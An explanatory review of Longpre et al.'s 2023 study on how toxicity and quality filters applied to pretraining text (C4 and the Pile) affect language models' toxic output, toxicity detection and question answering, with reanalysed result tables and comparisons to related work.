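# Longpre et al. (2023) on toxicity and quality filters in pretraining data

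## What the study tested and how

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained language models on differently filtered English text and compared their behaviour. Models trained without text that a classifier scored as toxic wrote less toxic text, but they were also worse at recognising toxic text and slightly worse at answering questions. Filtering out text that a classifier scored as low in quality improved most results, but the models wrote more toxic text.

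A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts well across a very large body of text. Finetuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of one task, such as answering questions. Pretraining is expensive, so developers do it rarely and many people build on the same pretrained model. A choice about the pretraining text therefore affects everything they build on that model.

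Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive contains a lot of advertising, repetition and unreadable text, as well as insults, threats and sexually explicit material, so developers filter it before training. Google used word lists for T5, DeepMind used the SafeSearch filter from Google's search engine for Gopher and Chinchilla, and the developers of GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA used classifiers that pick out "high-quality" pages. Longpre and colleagues point out that developers seldom explained why they had chosen a filter or how it affected the model.

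### What researchers already knew

Two papers from 2021 had found that making language models less toxic also made them worse in other ways. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text after removing documents with high toxicity scores. Their strictest filter left 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. Its predictions worsened more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

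In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 after pretraining by finetuning it on harmless text, steering its text generation, or discarding its worst outputs. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Xu and colleagues attributed the gap to the training data for toxicity classifiers, in which annotators had disproportionately labelled minority dialect and mentions of minority groups as toxic.

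Neither paper was designed to measure whether a model trained on less toxic text is worse at detecting toxicity. Welbl and colleagues did report one early sign that it is. A toxicity detector built on their most heavily filtered model scored 0.73 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, which was 0.05 lower than the same detector built on the unfiltered model.

The later study examined that question with many more models. Its eleven authors came from MIT, Cornell, Google Research and OpenAI, and did the work at Google. They posted *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* as a preprint on 22 May 2023 and revised it on 13 November. The peer-reviewed version appeared in June 2024 at the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL). It covers 28 models and uses some of them to examine two other subjects, the age of the training data and the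 mix of sources in it.

### From raw text to filtered text

In each experiment, the team used one filter to remove whole documents from a text collection, pretrained a model from scratch on the remaining documents, and compared it with a model pretrained on the unfiltered collection. The architecture and training settings stayed the same, so a systematic difference between the two models should come from the text.

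The study started with two collections, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, filtered to keep well-formed English. The usual version also drops any document that contains a word from a list of obscenities, but the team left that step out because they wanted to test it. The Pile mixes 22 sources, including web pages, books, research papers, computer code and court opinions. Its compilers had already excluded some sources as too toxic or explicit, so even the "unfiltered" Pile had been partly filtered for such content. The team removed near-duplicate documents from both collections.

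To measure toxicity, Longpre et al. used the Perspective API, an online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw trained it on comments from online forums that human annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats or hostility towards identity groups. It returns a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. The team removed documents that scored above a threshold T, testing values of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, with lower values removing more documents. They also tested the obscenity filter from the original C4, which discards any document containing a word on its list, regardless of context.

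Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit missing from its documentation. The average C4 document is about 2,600 characters long. If Longpre et al. submitted whole documents, a typical document's toxicity score was based on roughly its first fifth.

The quality filter was a classifier that Google had built for two earlier language models, GLaM and PaLM. This simple classifier uses the words in a document, but not their order, to estimate how closely the document resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Scores run from 0 for high quality to 1 for low. The team again removed documents that scored above a threshold, here 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7, and applied this filter only to C4.

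Each classifier also had an inverse filter, which removed documents from the other end of the scale. The inverse toxicity filter discarded the C4 documents that Perspective rated least toxic, with scores below 0.06. The inverse quality filter discarded the documents that the quality classifier rated best, with scores below 0.5. These runs help show whether a filter's effect depends on which text it removes. If removing any large block of text had the same effect, the ordinary filter and its inverse would move the scores in the same direction.

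Longpre and colleagues state that they have no ground truth for toxicity or quality, and that a "toxic" document is one that triggers the classifier. Both labels can differ from ordinary judgement. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective marked the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The quality classifier gives low scores to biomedical papers and computer code, which look little like Wikipedia or a novel.

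### The training budget

The main model, LM-XL, is a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 1.5 billion parameters, of the "decoder-only" type that reads text from left to right and predicts what comes next. Each LM-XL trained for 88,064 steps. At each step it processed 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, which gives

88,064 × 4,096 × 512 ≈ 185 billion tokens.

Every model had the same training budget, however much text the filter left, so a model trained on strictly filtered text went over some of it more than once. The table compares the budget with the size of each version of C4. The token counts come from Longpre and colleagues, except those marked "about", which are calculated from the share of text kept. The last column is the budget divided by the token count.

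| Version of C4 | Share of text kept | Tokens left (billions) | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 226 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity filter, T = 0.95 | 98% | 221 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity filter, T = 0.9 | 95% | 215 | 0.86 |
| Toxicity filter, T = 0.7 | 86% | 194 | 0.95 |
| Toxicity filter, T = 0.5 | 76% | 171 | 1.08 |
| Toxicity filter, T = 0.3 | 61% | 137 | 1.35 |
| Bad-word list | 79% | about 178 | 1.04 |
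| Inverse toxicity filter, T = 0.06 | 92% | about 208 | 0.89 |
| Quality filter, T = 0.975 | 91% | 205 | 0.90 |
| Quality filter, T = 0.95 | 84% | 190 | 0.97 |
| Quality filter, T = 0.9 | 73% | 166 | 1.11 |
| Quality filter, T = 0.7 | 46% | 103 | 1.79 |
| Inverse quality filter, T = 0.5 | 73% | about 166 | 1.11 |

A shortage of text cannot explain any harm from the milder toxicity filters, although the authors raise the possibility that a filter might hurt a model merely by leaving it less to train on. At T = 0.7 and above, the filtered collection still held more text than the model used in training, so the model saw as much fresh text as its unfiltered counterpart. It had to repeat text only at 0.5 and 0.3, and even at 0.3 it repeated little. The Pile is smaller, at 157 billion tokens, so even the model trained on the unfiltered version went through it slightly more than once.

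### The three measures

*Toxicity identification* is the ability to tell toxic text from other text. To measure this, the team finetuned each pretrained model separately on each of three labelled datasets and tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies, and Toxigen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups. DynaHate covers hate speech and was built in four rounds of adversarial examples, which are meant to be hard for a classifier. The team tested on rounds 3 and 4.

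The score on each test is the AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A finetuned model gives every text a number, and texts above a chosen cut-off count as toxic. A lower cut-off catches more toxic texts but also flags more harmless ones. The curve plots the share of toxic texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged at every possible cut-off, so researchers can use the area under it to compare models without choosing a cut-off. The area equals the chance that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

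*Toxic generation* is the tendency to write toxic text, which the team measured without finetuning the models. They gave each model the openings of web texts from a public set, RealToxicityPrompts, and sampled 25 continuations of each. They counted a continuation as toxic if its Perspective score was 0.5 or more. They reported the probability that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic, separately for toxic and harmless prompts. For the unfiltered C4 model, this probability was 42% on harmless prompts, which is higher than the share of its continuations that were toxic because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough for a prompt to count. The team also used a second set of prompts that mention people by gender, race or religion, which Google had developed for PaLM to look for representational bias. They sampled 50 continuations of each and averaged the share that was toxic,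 which was about 4% for the unfiltered C4 model.

The team used question answering as a proxy for general usefulness. They finetuned each model on the Natural Questions collection and tested it on 27 collections of questions about Wikipedia articles, news, books, school science, biomedicine and common sense. (The number is 30 in one passage of the paper.) Most of these differ from the finetuning questions, so the test measures how far an ability carries over to other kinds of questions. The score is F1, which in question answering measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one.

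The paper summarizes the results for each measure as the average percentage change from the unfiltered model. These changes are relative, not in percentage points, so a fall from 90 to 81 on one test counts as −10%. This gives a good deal of weight to the representational-bias prompts, where the starting rate is so low that a drop from 4% to 2% counts as −50%, the same as a drop from 84% to 42% on RealToxicityPrompts.

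Toxic generation is also the measure most open to doubt, because the study used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the output. Hartmann and colleagues, who cite the study among their examples of filtering with Perspective, object to this kind of arrangement because the scoring repeats the filter's errors and cannot expose them. The objection does not apply to the other two measures, which use their own labels and answers. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the output of their filtered models, and the human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's. They also found that after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as highly toxic were false positives. Results like these therefore probably get the direction of the change in toxicity right, but the size of the change is less certain.

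### Limits of the set-up, and whether anyone can repeat it

The study covers English only. For two of its three measures, it tests finetuned models, whereas most people now use language models by prompting them with a typed request. The authors expected the findings to carry over to prompting but could not confirm this. They also ran each pretraining only once because of the cost, so it is unclear how much two identical runs would differ. The results for unfiltered C4 may give some indication. They appear twice, as the baseline for the toxicity filters and again for the quality filters, and the two sets differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames (91.2 against 93.1) and 1.6 points on round 3 of DynaHate (89.0 against 87.4).

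The study was hard to repeat exactly because Google owns the quality classifier, and Longpre and colleagues write that "organizational constraints" kept them from releasing the models or the code. But they published the training settings in detail, and both text collections were public.

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, and Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) warned in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that such changes undermine comparisons between studies. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the classifier, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Longpre's team did most of their filtering and scoring within a short period, so their models remain roughly comparable with one another. Comparing their toxicity figures with those in other papers is riskier. Jigsaw offered no access to earlier versions, so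 nobody outside the company can recover the 2023 classifier.

The study's toxicity filter used Perspective API, which Jigsaw will run only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February, so as of early December 2026 only existing users can score text. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which will help with old benchmarks, but the archive is too small to cover C4, which has more than 350 million documents. A team rerunning the toxicity experiments in 2027 would have to filter the text with a different classifier, and would therefore be testing the same idea with a different definition of "toxic".

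## What toxicity filtering did to the models

On C4, stricter filtering reduced toxic generation further, but it also further worsened toxicity identification and, to a lesser extent, question answering. The inverse filter had the opposite effect on all three measures. The table shows the average changes that Longpre and colleagues report, relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4. A plus means better performance for identification and question answering, but more toxic output for toxic generation.

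| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, T = 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| T = 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| T = 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| T = 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
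| Bad-word list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% | not reported |

At T = 0.3, question-answering performance fell by 4.4% on questions about web text, 3.8% on Wikipedia, and only 0.3% on academic and exam questions. The inverse filter improved performance most on academic questions (+4.9%) and common sense (+4.1%), and slightly reduced it on web text (−1.4%).

In the main text of the conference version, Longpre and colleagues report the wrong question-answering losses for T = 0.5. They give an average loss of 2.7% and a loss of 3.5% on contrast sets (questions altered slightly to make them harder), but both figures are for T = 0.3. The full results in the appendix put the T = 0.5 losses at 2.1% and 0.1%. The conference poster repeats the error, so anyone quoting either summary overstates the average loss.

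On the Pile the pattern was the same but weaker. The team report no question-answering results for the toxicity-filtered versions of this collection.

| Filter on the Pile | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.95 | 99% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| T = 0.9 | 97% | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| T = 0.7 | 91% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
| T = 0.5 | 81% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| T = 0.3 | 60% | −2.7% | −31.1% |
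| Bad-word list | 71% | −1.6% | −28.0% |

At T = 0.3 the filter removed about two fifths of each collection, but the Pile model's ability to identify toxicity fell only half as much as the C4 model's, and its toxic output fell far less. The paper does not explain the difference. Document length may be part of the reason. Pile documents are on average 2.4 times as long as those in C4, and if Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues found, the filter would have missed more toxic passages in the Pile.

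The word list did surprisingly well for a crude tool. On the Pile, it reduced toxic generation about as much as a Perspective filter removing the same amount of text would have, judging by the results for Perspective thresholds that removed more and less text. On C4, it reduced toxic generation somewhat less than a comparable Perspective filter would have.

### The scores behind the averages

The next table shows the identification scores for four of the C4 models. The unfiltered model has two columns because the paper reports two sets of scores for it.

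| Test set | Unfiltered (toxicity results) | Unfiltered (quality results) | Inverse filter | T = 0.5 | T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| Toxigen | 91.1 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| Mean | 88.9 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 84.3 |

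At T = 0.3 the score on Social Bias Frames falls from 91.2 to 89.4. That is a loss of 1.8 points, or 2.0% of 91.2. The same sum gives losses of 1.0% on Toxigen, 7.8% on round 3 of DynaHate and 10.2% on round 4, and the reported figure is their mean:

(2.0 + 1.0 + 7.8 + 10.2) / 4 ≈ 5.2%.

DynaHate accounts for 86% of that total. Its examples were written to fool classifiers, so the strictest filter mainly hurt the model on hard cases. The average loss on the other two datasets was 1.5%. The Pile model at T = 0.3 did not drop as sharply on DynaHate, losing 3.8% and 3.3%. A loss of 2% to 3% may be more typical of heavy filtering.

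Stating a loss as a percentage of an already high score can make it look smaller than it is. Subtracting the score from 100% gives the share of pairs, each with one toxic and one harmless text, that a model ranks in the wrong order. On average, this error rate was 11.1% for the unfiltered model, 12.7% for the model filtered at T = 0.5, and 15.7% for the model filtered at T = 0.3, about two fifths higher than for the unfiltered model. With the inverse filter, it was 9.9%.

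The average reduction in toxic generation also varied widely by type of prompt. At T = 0.3, toxic generation fell by 35% for toxic prompts, 53% for harmless prompts, and 69% for prompts about gender, race and religion. Even this most heavily filtered C4 model produced at least one toxic continuation for 55.0% of toxic prompts, compared with 84.6% for the unfiltered model. Filtering at this level is therefore not enough on its own to stop a model from responding to toxic prompts with toxic text.

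The figures of 55.0% and 84.6% are the chances of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a prompt. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, they would correspond to about 3% and 7% per continuation. Prompts differ, so the true average rates are probably higher, but the calculation suggests that filtering more than halved the rate even on toxic prompts.

### Chance variation between runs

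With only one run per model, the two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 are the only evidence of how much scores vary by chance. Neither the preprint nor the conference version explains why the two sets differ. The team may have trained a second model, or only repeated the finetuning and the sampling. If they did not repeat the pretraining, the gap would not include the variation it adds.

The two identification means are only about 0.1 point apart because a gain of 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames happens to cancel losses on DynaHate. If the variation on the four sets is independent, differences of this size would typically leave the means about 0.65 points apart. The two mildest filters lowered the mean by 0.6 and 0.8 points, so their effect on identification could be due to chance. The drops of 1.4 points at T = 0.7 and 1.6 points at T = 0.5 are more convincing, and the drop of 4.6 points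 at T = 0.3 is far larger than the typical chance difference.

The order of the results is better evidence than any single comparison. On both C4 and the Pile, each stricter threshold gave a lower identification average than the one before. Five results in random order would line up this way on a given collection once in 120 times. The comparison between filtered models also does not depend on the disputed baseline. Using the other set of unfiltered scores for C4 changes the average loss only from 5.2% to 5.1% at T = 0.3, and from 1.8% to 1.6% or 1.7% at T = 0.5. The choice of baseline matters much more for single datasets. For example, the inverse filter's gain on Social Bias Frames shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.1.

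Toxic generation varies more. The two unfiltered results for the prompts about gender, race and religion are 3.9% and 3.4%, and that gap alone shifts the generation average by more than 4%. The 9.0% fall at T = 0.9 is therefore weak evidence, but the falls at T = 0.7 and below are too large to dismiss.

Independent results from Welbl and colleagues support these findings. When they kept 57% of the documents in C4, their model's toxicity figure fell from 87% to 56% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 20% for harmless ones. Longpre and colleagues kept 61% of the text at T = 0.3, and their figures fell from 85% to 55% and from 42% to 20%. The two studies agree less closely when about 85% of the data is kept. In that case, the figures for toxic and harmless prompts fell to 63% and 28% in Welbl's study, and to 71% and 35% in Longpre's.

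The thresholds are not comparable between the two studies. Welbl's team removed 15% of documents at a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre's removed 14% of the text at 0.7. This is partly because Welbl's team used the standard C4, from which the word list had already removed many of the worst documents. For developers applying these results, the share of text removed is a better guide than the threshold.

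### Less text, or different text?

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the loss in question answering may come from having less text to train on. They did not train a comparison model on data with the same amount of text removed at random, which would have tested this directly.

The unfiltered model was trained on only 82% of C4. If the team shuffled the documents, it already serves as a control trained on a random 82% of the collection, so a separate control experiment is hardly needed for the milder filters. The filter at T = 0.7 left more than 82% of C4, but the model trained on that data still lost 1.6% on toxicity identification and 1.2% on question answering.

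A shortage of text does not seem to have been the main cause of the lower scores, though it could have done some harm at T = 0.5 and T = 0.3, where the models trained on some text more than once. Three filters left similar amounts of C4 but had different effects on the question-answering average. The quality filter that left 73% raised it by 1.2%, the toxicity filter that left 76% lowered it by 2.0%, and the inverse quality filter, which also left 73%, lowered it by 3.1%. Repetition does not explain the drop in toxicity identification well either. At T = 0.3, the Pile model went through its text almost twice and the C4 model only 1.35 times, but the C4 model's score fell more.

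The text that the toxicity filter removes is therefore the more likely explanation. Highly toxic documents in C4 are on average 2.5 times as long as other documents, and the quality classifier also rates them above average. Discarding them deprives the model of long, well-written text as well as toxic language. A run that removes documents at random would still be useful at T = 0.3, where it could show how much of the 2.7% loss comes from repetition.

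In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tried a different control, keeping the amount of text the same. They substituted harmless passages for every passage that had a Perspective score of at least 0.5, about 4% of their text. Across four models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, performance on general benchmarks rose by less than 1%, and detection of offensive text rose by 2.5%. When they removed toxic documents without replacing them, a 357-million-parameter model lost 1% on the benchmarks and 8% on detection.

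Noise explains the contrast better than the amount of missing text does, because the second filter removed only 2.5% of the documents, far too few for scarcity to reduce a model's ability by 8%. The NVIDIA team showed its models 32 labelled examples in the prompt instead of finetuning them for detection, and in a larger model of 8.3 billion parameters the replacement filter came with a gain of 11.5%. Results that vary this much cannot settle the question, but they do give a reason to doubt that removing the most toxic few per cent of a collection harms identification. This fits the negligible losses at T = 0.95 and T = 0.9 on C4. The results have little bearing on filters that remove a quarter of the text or more.

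The inverse filter's effect is harder to explain. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raised the share of text with toxicity scores above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%, but toxic generation rose by 15.6%. Removing the most toxic 2% left toxic generation unchanged. Perhaps the least toxic documents in C4 are also poor training text for other reasons, in which case part of the inverse filter's benefit is unrelated to toxicity. The quality filters, which target poor text directly, also improved toxicity identification and question answering while increasing toxic output. However, the inverse filter's results come from a single run, so they could be due to chance.

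### One classifier for both jobs

Using Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the models' output could exaggerate the benefit of filtering. For example, if the classifier wrongly marks harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, the filter removes them and the model writes fewer of them. Its toxicity score then improves even though it is no less abusive.

Toxicity scores may also overstate how much toxicity is left in a heavily filtered model. Welbl and colleagues found that 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from their most heavily filtered model contained the word "gay", which often triggers false positives.

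Human ratings suggest that the fall in toxicity is real and large. Welbl's team prompted their unfiltered and most filtered models with the openings of tweets, and had annotators rate 100 continuations for each model and dialect. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in white-aligned English. The samples are small and the margins of error wide, but the proportional falls are similar to the falls in Perspective's scores for the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues had no human ratings, so the 52.1% at T = 0.3 is best read as "roughly half".

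### The advice and what it assumes

Longpre and colleagues conclude from these results that developers should use pretraining to make a model good at identifying toxicity, and curb toxic output afterwards. They suggest doing this with instruction tuning, which finetunes a model on examples of requests and suitable responses, and with methods that steer a model as it generates text. They recommend that developers whose models will mainly deal with toxic material, for instance in content moderation, go further and apply an inverse filter.

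The evidence for the second recommendation is weak. Among the toxicity-filtered models, the inverse filter gave the best identification score on all four datasets, but the strictest quality filter equalled or beat it on three of them. A moderation team could have had the same benefit from the quality filter, with a smaller rise in toxic output.

The more general advice assumes that later measures work at least as well on a model trained on toxic text. The study did not test this, since it did not instruction-tune or steer any of its models. Welbl and colleagues offer some support. They generated up to four continuations with their unfiltered model and used a separate classifier to pick a harmless one. This lowered the chance of toxic output in 25 tries from 87% to 31% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% on harmless ones. Their strictest training filter lowered it to 41% and 17%. *When Bad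 Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to pretraining made steered models less toxic, although it made the base model more toxic.

But Welbl's team got the lowest rates, 8% and 1%, by combining the strictest training filter with the output filter. A developer who follows the advice gives up that extra reduction to get a model that is better at identifying toxicity. That makes more sense for a moderation tool, which needs to recognise abuse, than for a children's writing assistant, which mostly needs to avoid producing it.

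Later measures also have drawbacks. Xu and colleagues had already found that steering can damage a model's handling of text about minorities more than its handling of other text. An output filter protects only the people who use the model through it. Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can run it without the filter, but they would have to train the model further to teach it something it never learned in pretraining.

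Toxic text can also be labeled instead of deleted or left as it is. Prabhumoye and colleagues added a short sentence before many passages to state whether the passage was toxic. When each prompt began with the harmless label, the chance of a toxic continuation fell by 61%, compared with 17% for their replacement filter, and detection of offensive text improved by 1.3%. Most of the reduction disappeared without the label, so this method also depends on whoever runs the model to add it.

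## What quality filtering did to the models

Every quality filter that Longpre and colleagues tried on C4 improved question answering on average, and all but the mildest improved toxicity identification. However, the models also generated more toxic text with every filter. The table shows the average changes they report, relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4. A plus under toxic generation means more toxic output.

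| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, T = 0.5 | 73% | −0.9% | +9.7% | −3.1% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.975 | 91% | −0.1% | +7.3% | +2.5% |
| T = 0.95 | 84% | +1.1% | +10.4% | +1.0% |
| T = 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% | +11.1% | +1.2% |
| T = 0.7 | 46% | +1.8% | +9.6% | +0.7% |

The caption of the paper's results table is partly wrong. It describes quality filtering as reducing the models' ability to identify toxicity, but the figures in the table show a rise at every threshold except the weakest. The main text and the chart of the same results also report a rise. Longpre and colleagues probably adapted the caption from the one for the toxicity table, which has nearly the same wording. The mistake also appears in the conference version.

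### Which questions gained

The gains in question answering were uneven.

| Filter on C4 | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, T = 0.5 | −5.0% | −4.5% | +2.1% | −2.2% | −2.7% | +1.2% | −6.4% |
| T = 0.975 | +1.2% | +0.7% | −2.2% | +6.1% | +6.4% | +4.7% | +6.1% |
| T = 0.95 | −1.2% | +1.0% | −4.0% | +3.7% | −0.3% | +3.2% | +4.9% |
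| T = 0.9 | −0.3% | +0.8% | −3.5% | +1.8% | +1.0% | +1.9% | +6.8% |
| T = 0.7 | −1.2% | +0.8% | −6.7% | +1.7% | +0.8% | +2.0% | +4.2% |

The mildest filter, which removed only the worst 9% of the text, helped most, and scores on biomedical and academic questions rose by more than 6%. The academic gain disappeared when the filter removed another 7% of the text, which suggests that some of the improvement was luck. Another experiment gives an idea of how much luck matters. The team removed one source at a time from the Pile and trained a new model on the rest. Removing chat logs, emails and subtitles, about 1% of the text, raised scores in some categories by 3.5% and lowered others by 3.7%, but changed the overall average by only 0.4%. The averages are therefore more reliable than the scores for single categories, but the average gain of 0.7% at T = 0.7 is still small.

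Books was the only category whose score fell at every threshold, which is odd because the classifier treats books as a model of good text. But the category consists of a single dataset, NarrativeQA, whose score seems to change for reasons unrelated to books. Removing all books from the Pile raised the score by 1.0%, and removing biomedical papers raised it by 3.9%. Only the 6.7% loss at T = 0.7 is clearly larger than these changes.

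Filtering lowered performance on Wikipedia questions at three of the four thresholds and on academic questions at one, although the chart's caption states that it helped every category except books. The conference version drops the books column, which raises the averages by 0.1 or 0.2 points, but its caption still mentions the exception for books.

### Why measured quality did not predict the gains

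Longpre and colleagues conclude that a domain's measured quality does not predict how much filtering helps with questions about it. The classifier scores the Pile's biomedical and academic papers at about 0.3 times the collection's average quality, and Wikipedia at 3.0 times. Yet filtering at T = 0.975 helped most on biomedical and academic questions and only a little on Wikipedia questions.

This is less surprising than the category names suggest. Three of the four "biomedical" datasets also belong to the "academic" group, and all three consist of school science questions, which require clear explanations more than research papers. Scores on academic questions rose by 2.2% when the team removed academic papers from the Pile, so we can't infer much about what these questions need from the low quality scores of research papers.

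The way such classifiers work may explain the rest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse classifiers that learn to tell a set of good reference texts from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the document among the reference texts and p_web(x) its probability among web pages. (Here a high score is good, the reverse of the scale in Longpre's study.) If two documents are equally typical of the reference texts, the one that is rarer on the web scores higher. The filter therefore favours text unlike the ordinary web, which may not be the text most like the references.

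Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Accuracy generally rose on ARC-Easy, one of the school science sets in Longpre's study. But with two of the reference collections, the strictest selections produced models that predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did. Longpre's results look similar. Accuracy rose on science questions but rose little or fell on questions about Wikipedia and books, the classifier's main references. The parallel is loose because Nait Saada's team measured how well models predicted the reference texts, while Longpre's measured question answering.

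Quality classifiers can also reward style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a text to resemble Wikipedia can raise its "educational" score enough to get it past a filter.

The classifier does pick out useful text, though. The filter at T = 0.9 and the inverse filter left the same amount of C4, but performance on contrast sets rose 6.8% with the first and fell 6.4% with the second. Performance on Wikipedia questions barely changed with the ordinary filter but fell 5.0% with the inverse one. Longpre and colleagues infer that performance on these questions depends more on having the best text than on removing the worst. The equal dataset sizes support this inference, because the amount of data can't explain the difference between the two filters.

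The benefit of filtering may not hold at every scale. LM-XL had no shortage of fresh text, whereas *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) trained models repeatedly on small samples of raw Common Crawl. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted text better when trained on the raw sample than on any of five filtered versions. A 15-million-parameter model did better with four of the five filters, however long it trained.

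Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become the best choice once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 600 million times the computation used to train LM-XL, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Quality filtering should therefore remain worthwhile for models far larger than those Longpre et al. studied.

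### Why the models wrote more toxic text

In C4, highly toxic documents have 1.2 times the average predicted quality, and high-quality documents are slightly more toxic than average. Removing low-quality text therefore leaves a slightly more toxic collection, which is why the quality and toxicity filters do not have opposite effects. A quality filter would reduce toxic output if low-quality pages were also the most abusive.

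Books are the clearest example. In the Pile they have about 3.5 times the average toxicity and 1.9 times the average quality. They contain well-edited sentences, but also strong language, violence and sex. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found pornographic dialogue and hateful slurs in BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. (The Pile includes a successor to it.)

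The books' average toxicity score works out to about 0.5 on Perspective's scale. That is surprisingly high if Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, which in many books are a title page. The team may have scored long documents in pieces or used a version of the classifier without that limit.

News is another example of text that can score as both high-quality and toxic. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) used their own classifiers to label more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. Pages on "sensitive subjects", mostly news reports on topics such as war and protests, had the third-highest share of high-quality documents of any subject area, but also scored as highly toxic. Adult pages and online communities were the most toxic and mostly low in quality, so toxic text was common at both ends of the quality scale.

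The source-removal runs test the role of books more directly. The next table lists their results alongside the measured toxicity and quality of each source, where 1.0 is the average for the Pile.

| Source removed from the Pile | Share of text | Toxicity | Quality | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | 1.1 | 1.2 | −1.9% | −2.1% | −4.8% |
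| Code and mathematics | 19% | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.2% | +0.6% | −0.1% |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| Academic papers | 13% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0% | −1.2% | +0.2% |
| Legal texts | 9% | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.4% | +0.8% | −0.6% |
| Books | 7% | 3.5 | 1.9 | −1.3% | −6.2% | −2.7% |
| OpenWebText2 | 7% | 1.2 | 1.8 | −1.5% | −5.2% | −1.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.4% | +4.2% | −0.3% |
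| Chat, email and subtitles | 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | +0.1% | +0.4% | +0.4% |

Removing either books or OpenWebText2 (web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at identifying it and at answering questions. Removing Common Crawl had the same effects, but reduced toxic output less. Only these three removals lowered the score on all four identification datasets. They lowered the identification average by 1.3% to 1.9%, while the other six removals changed it by at most 0.4%, so these losses are probably real.

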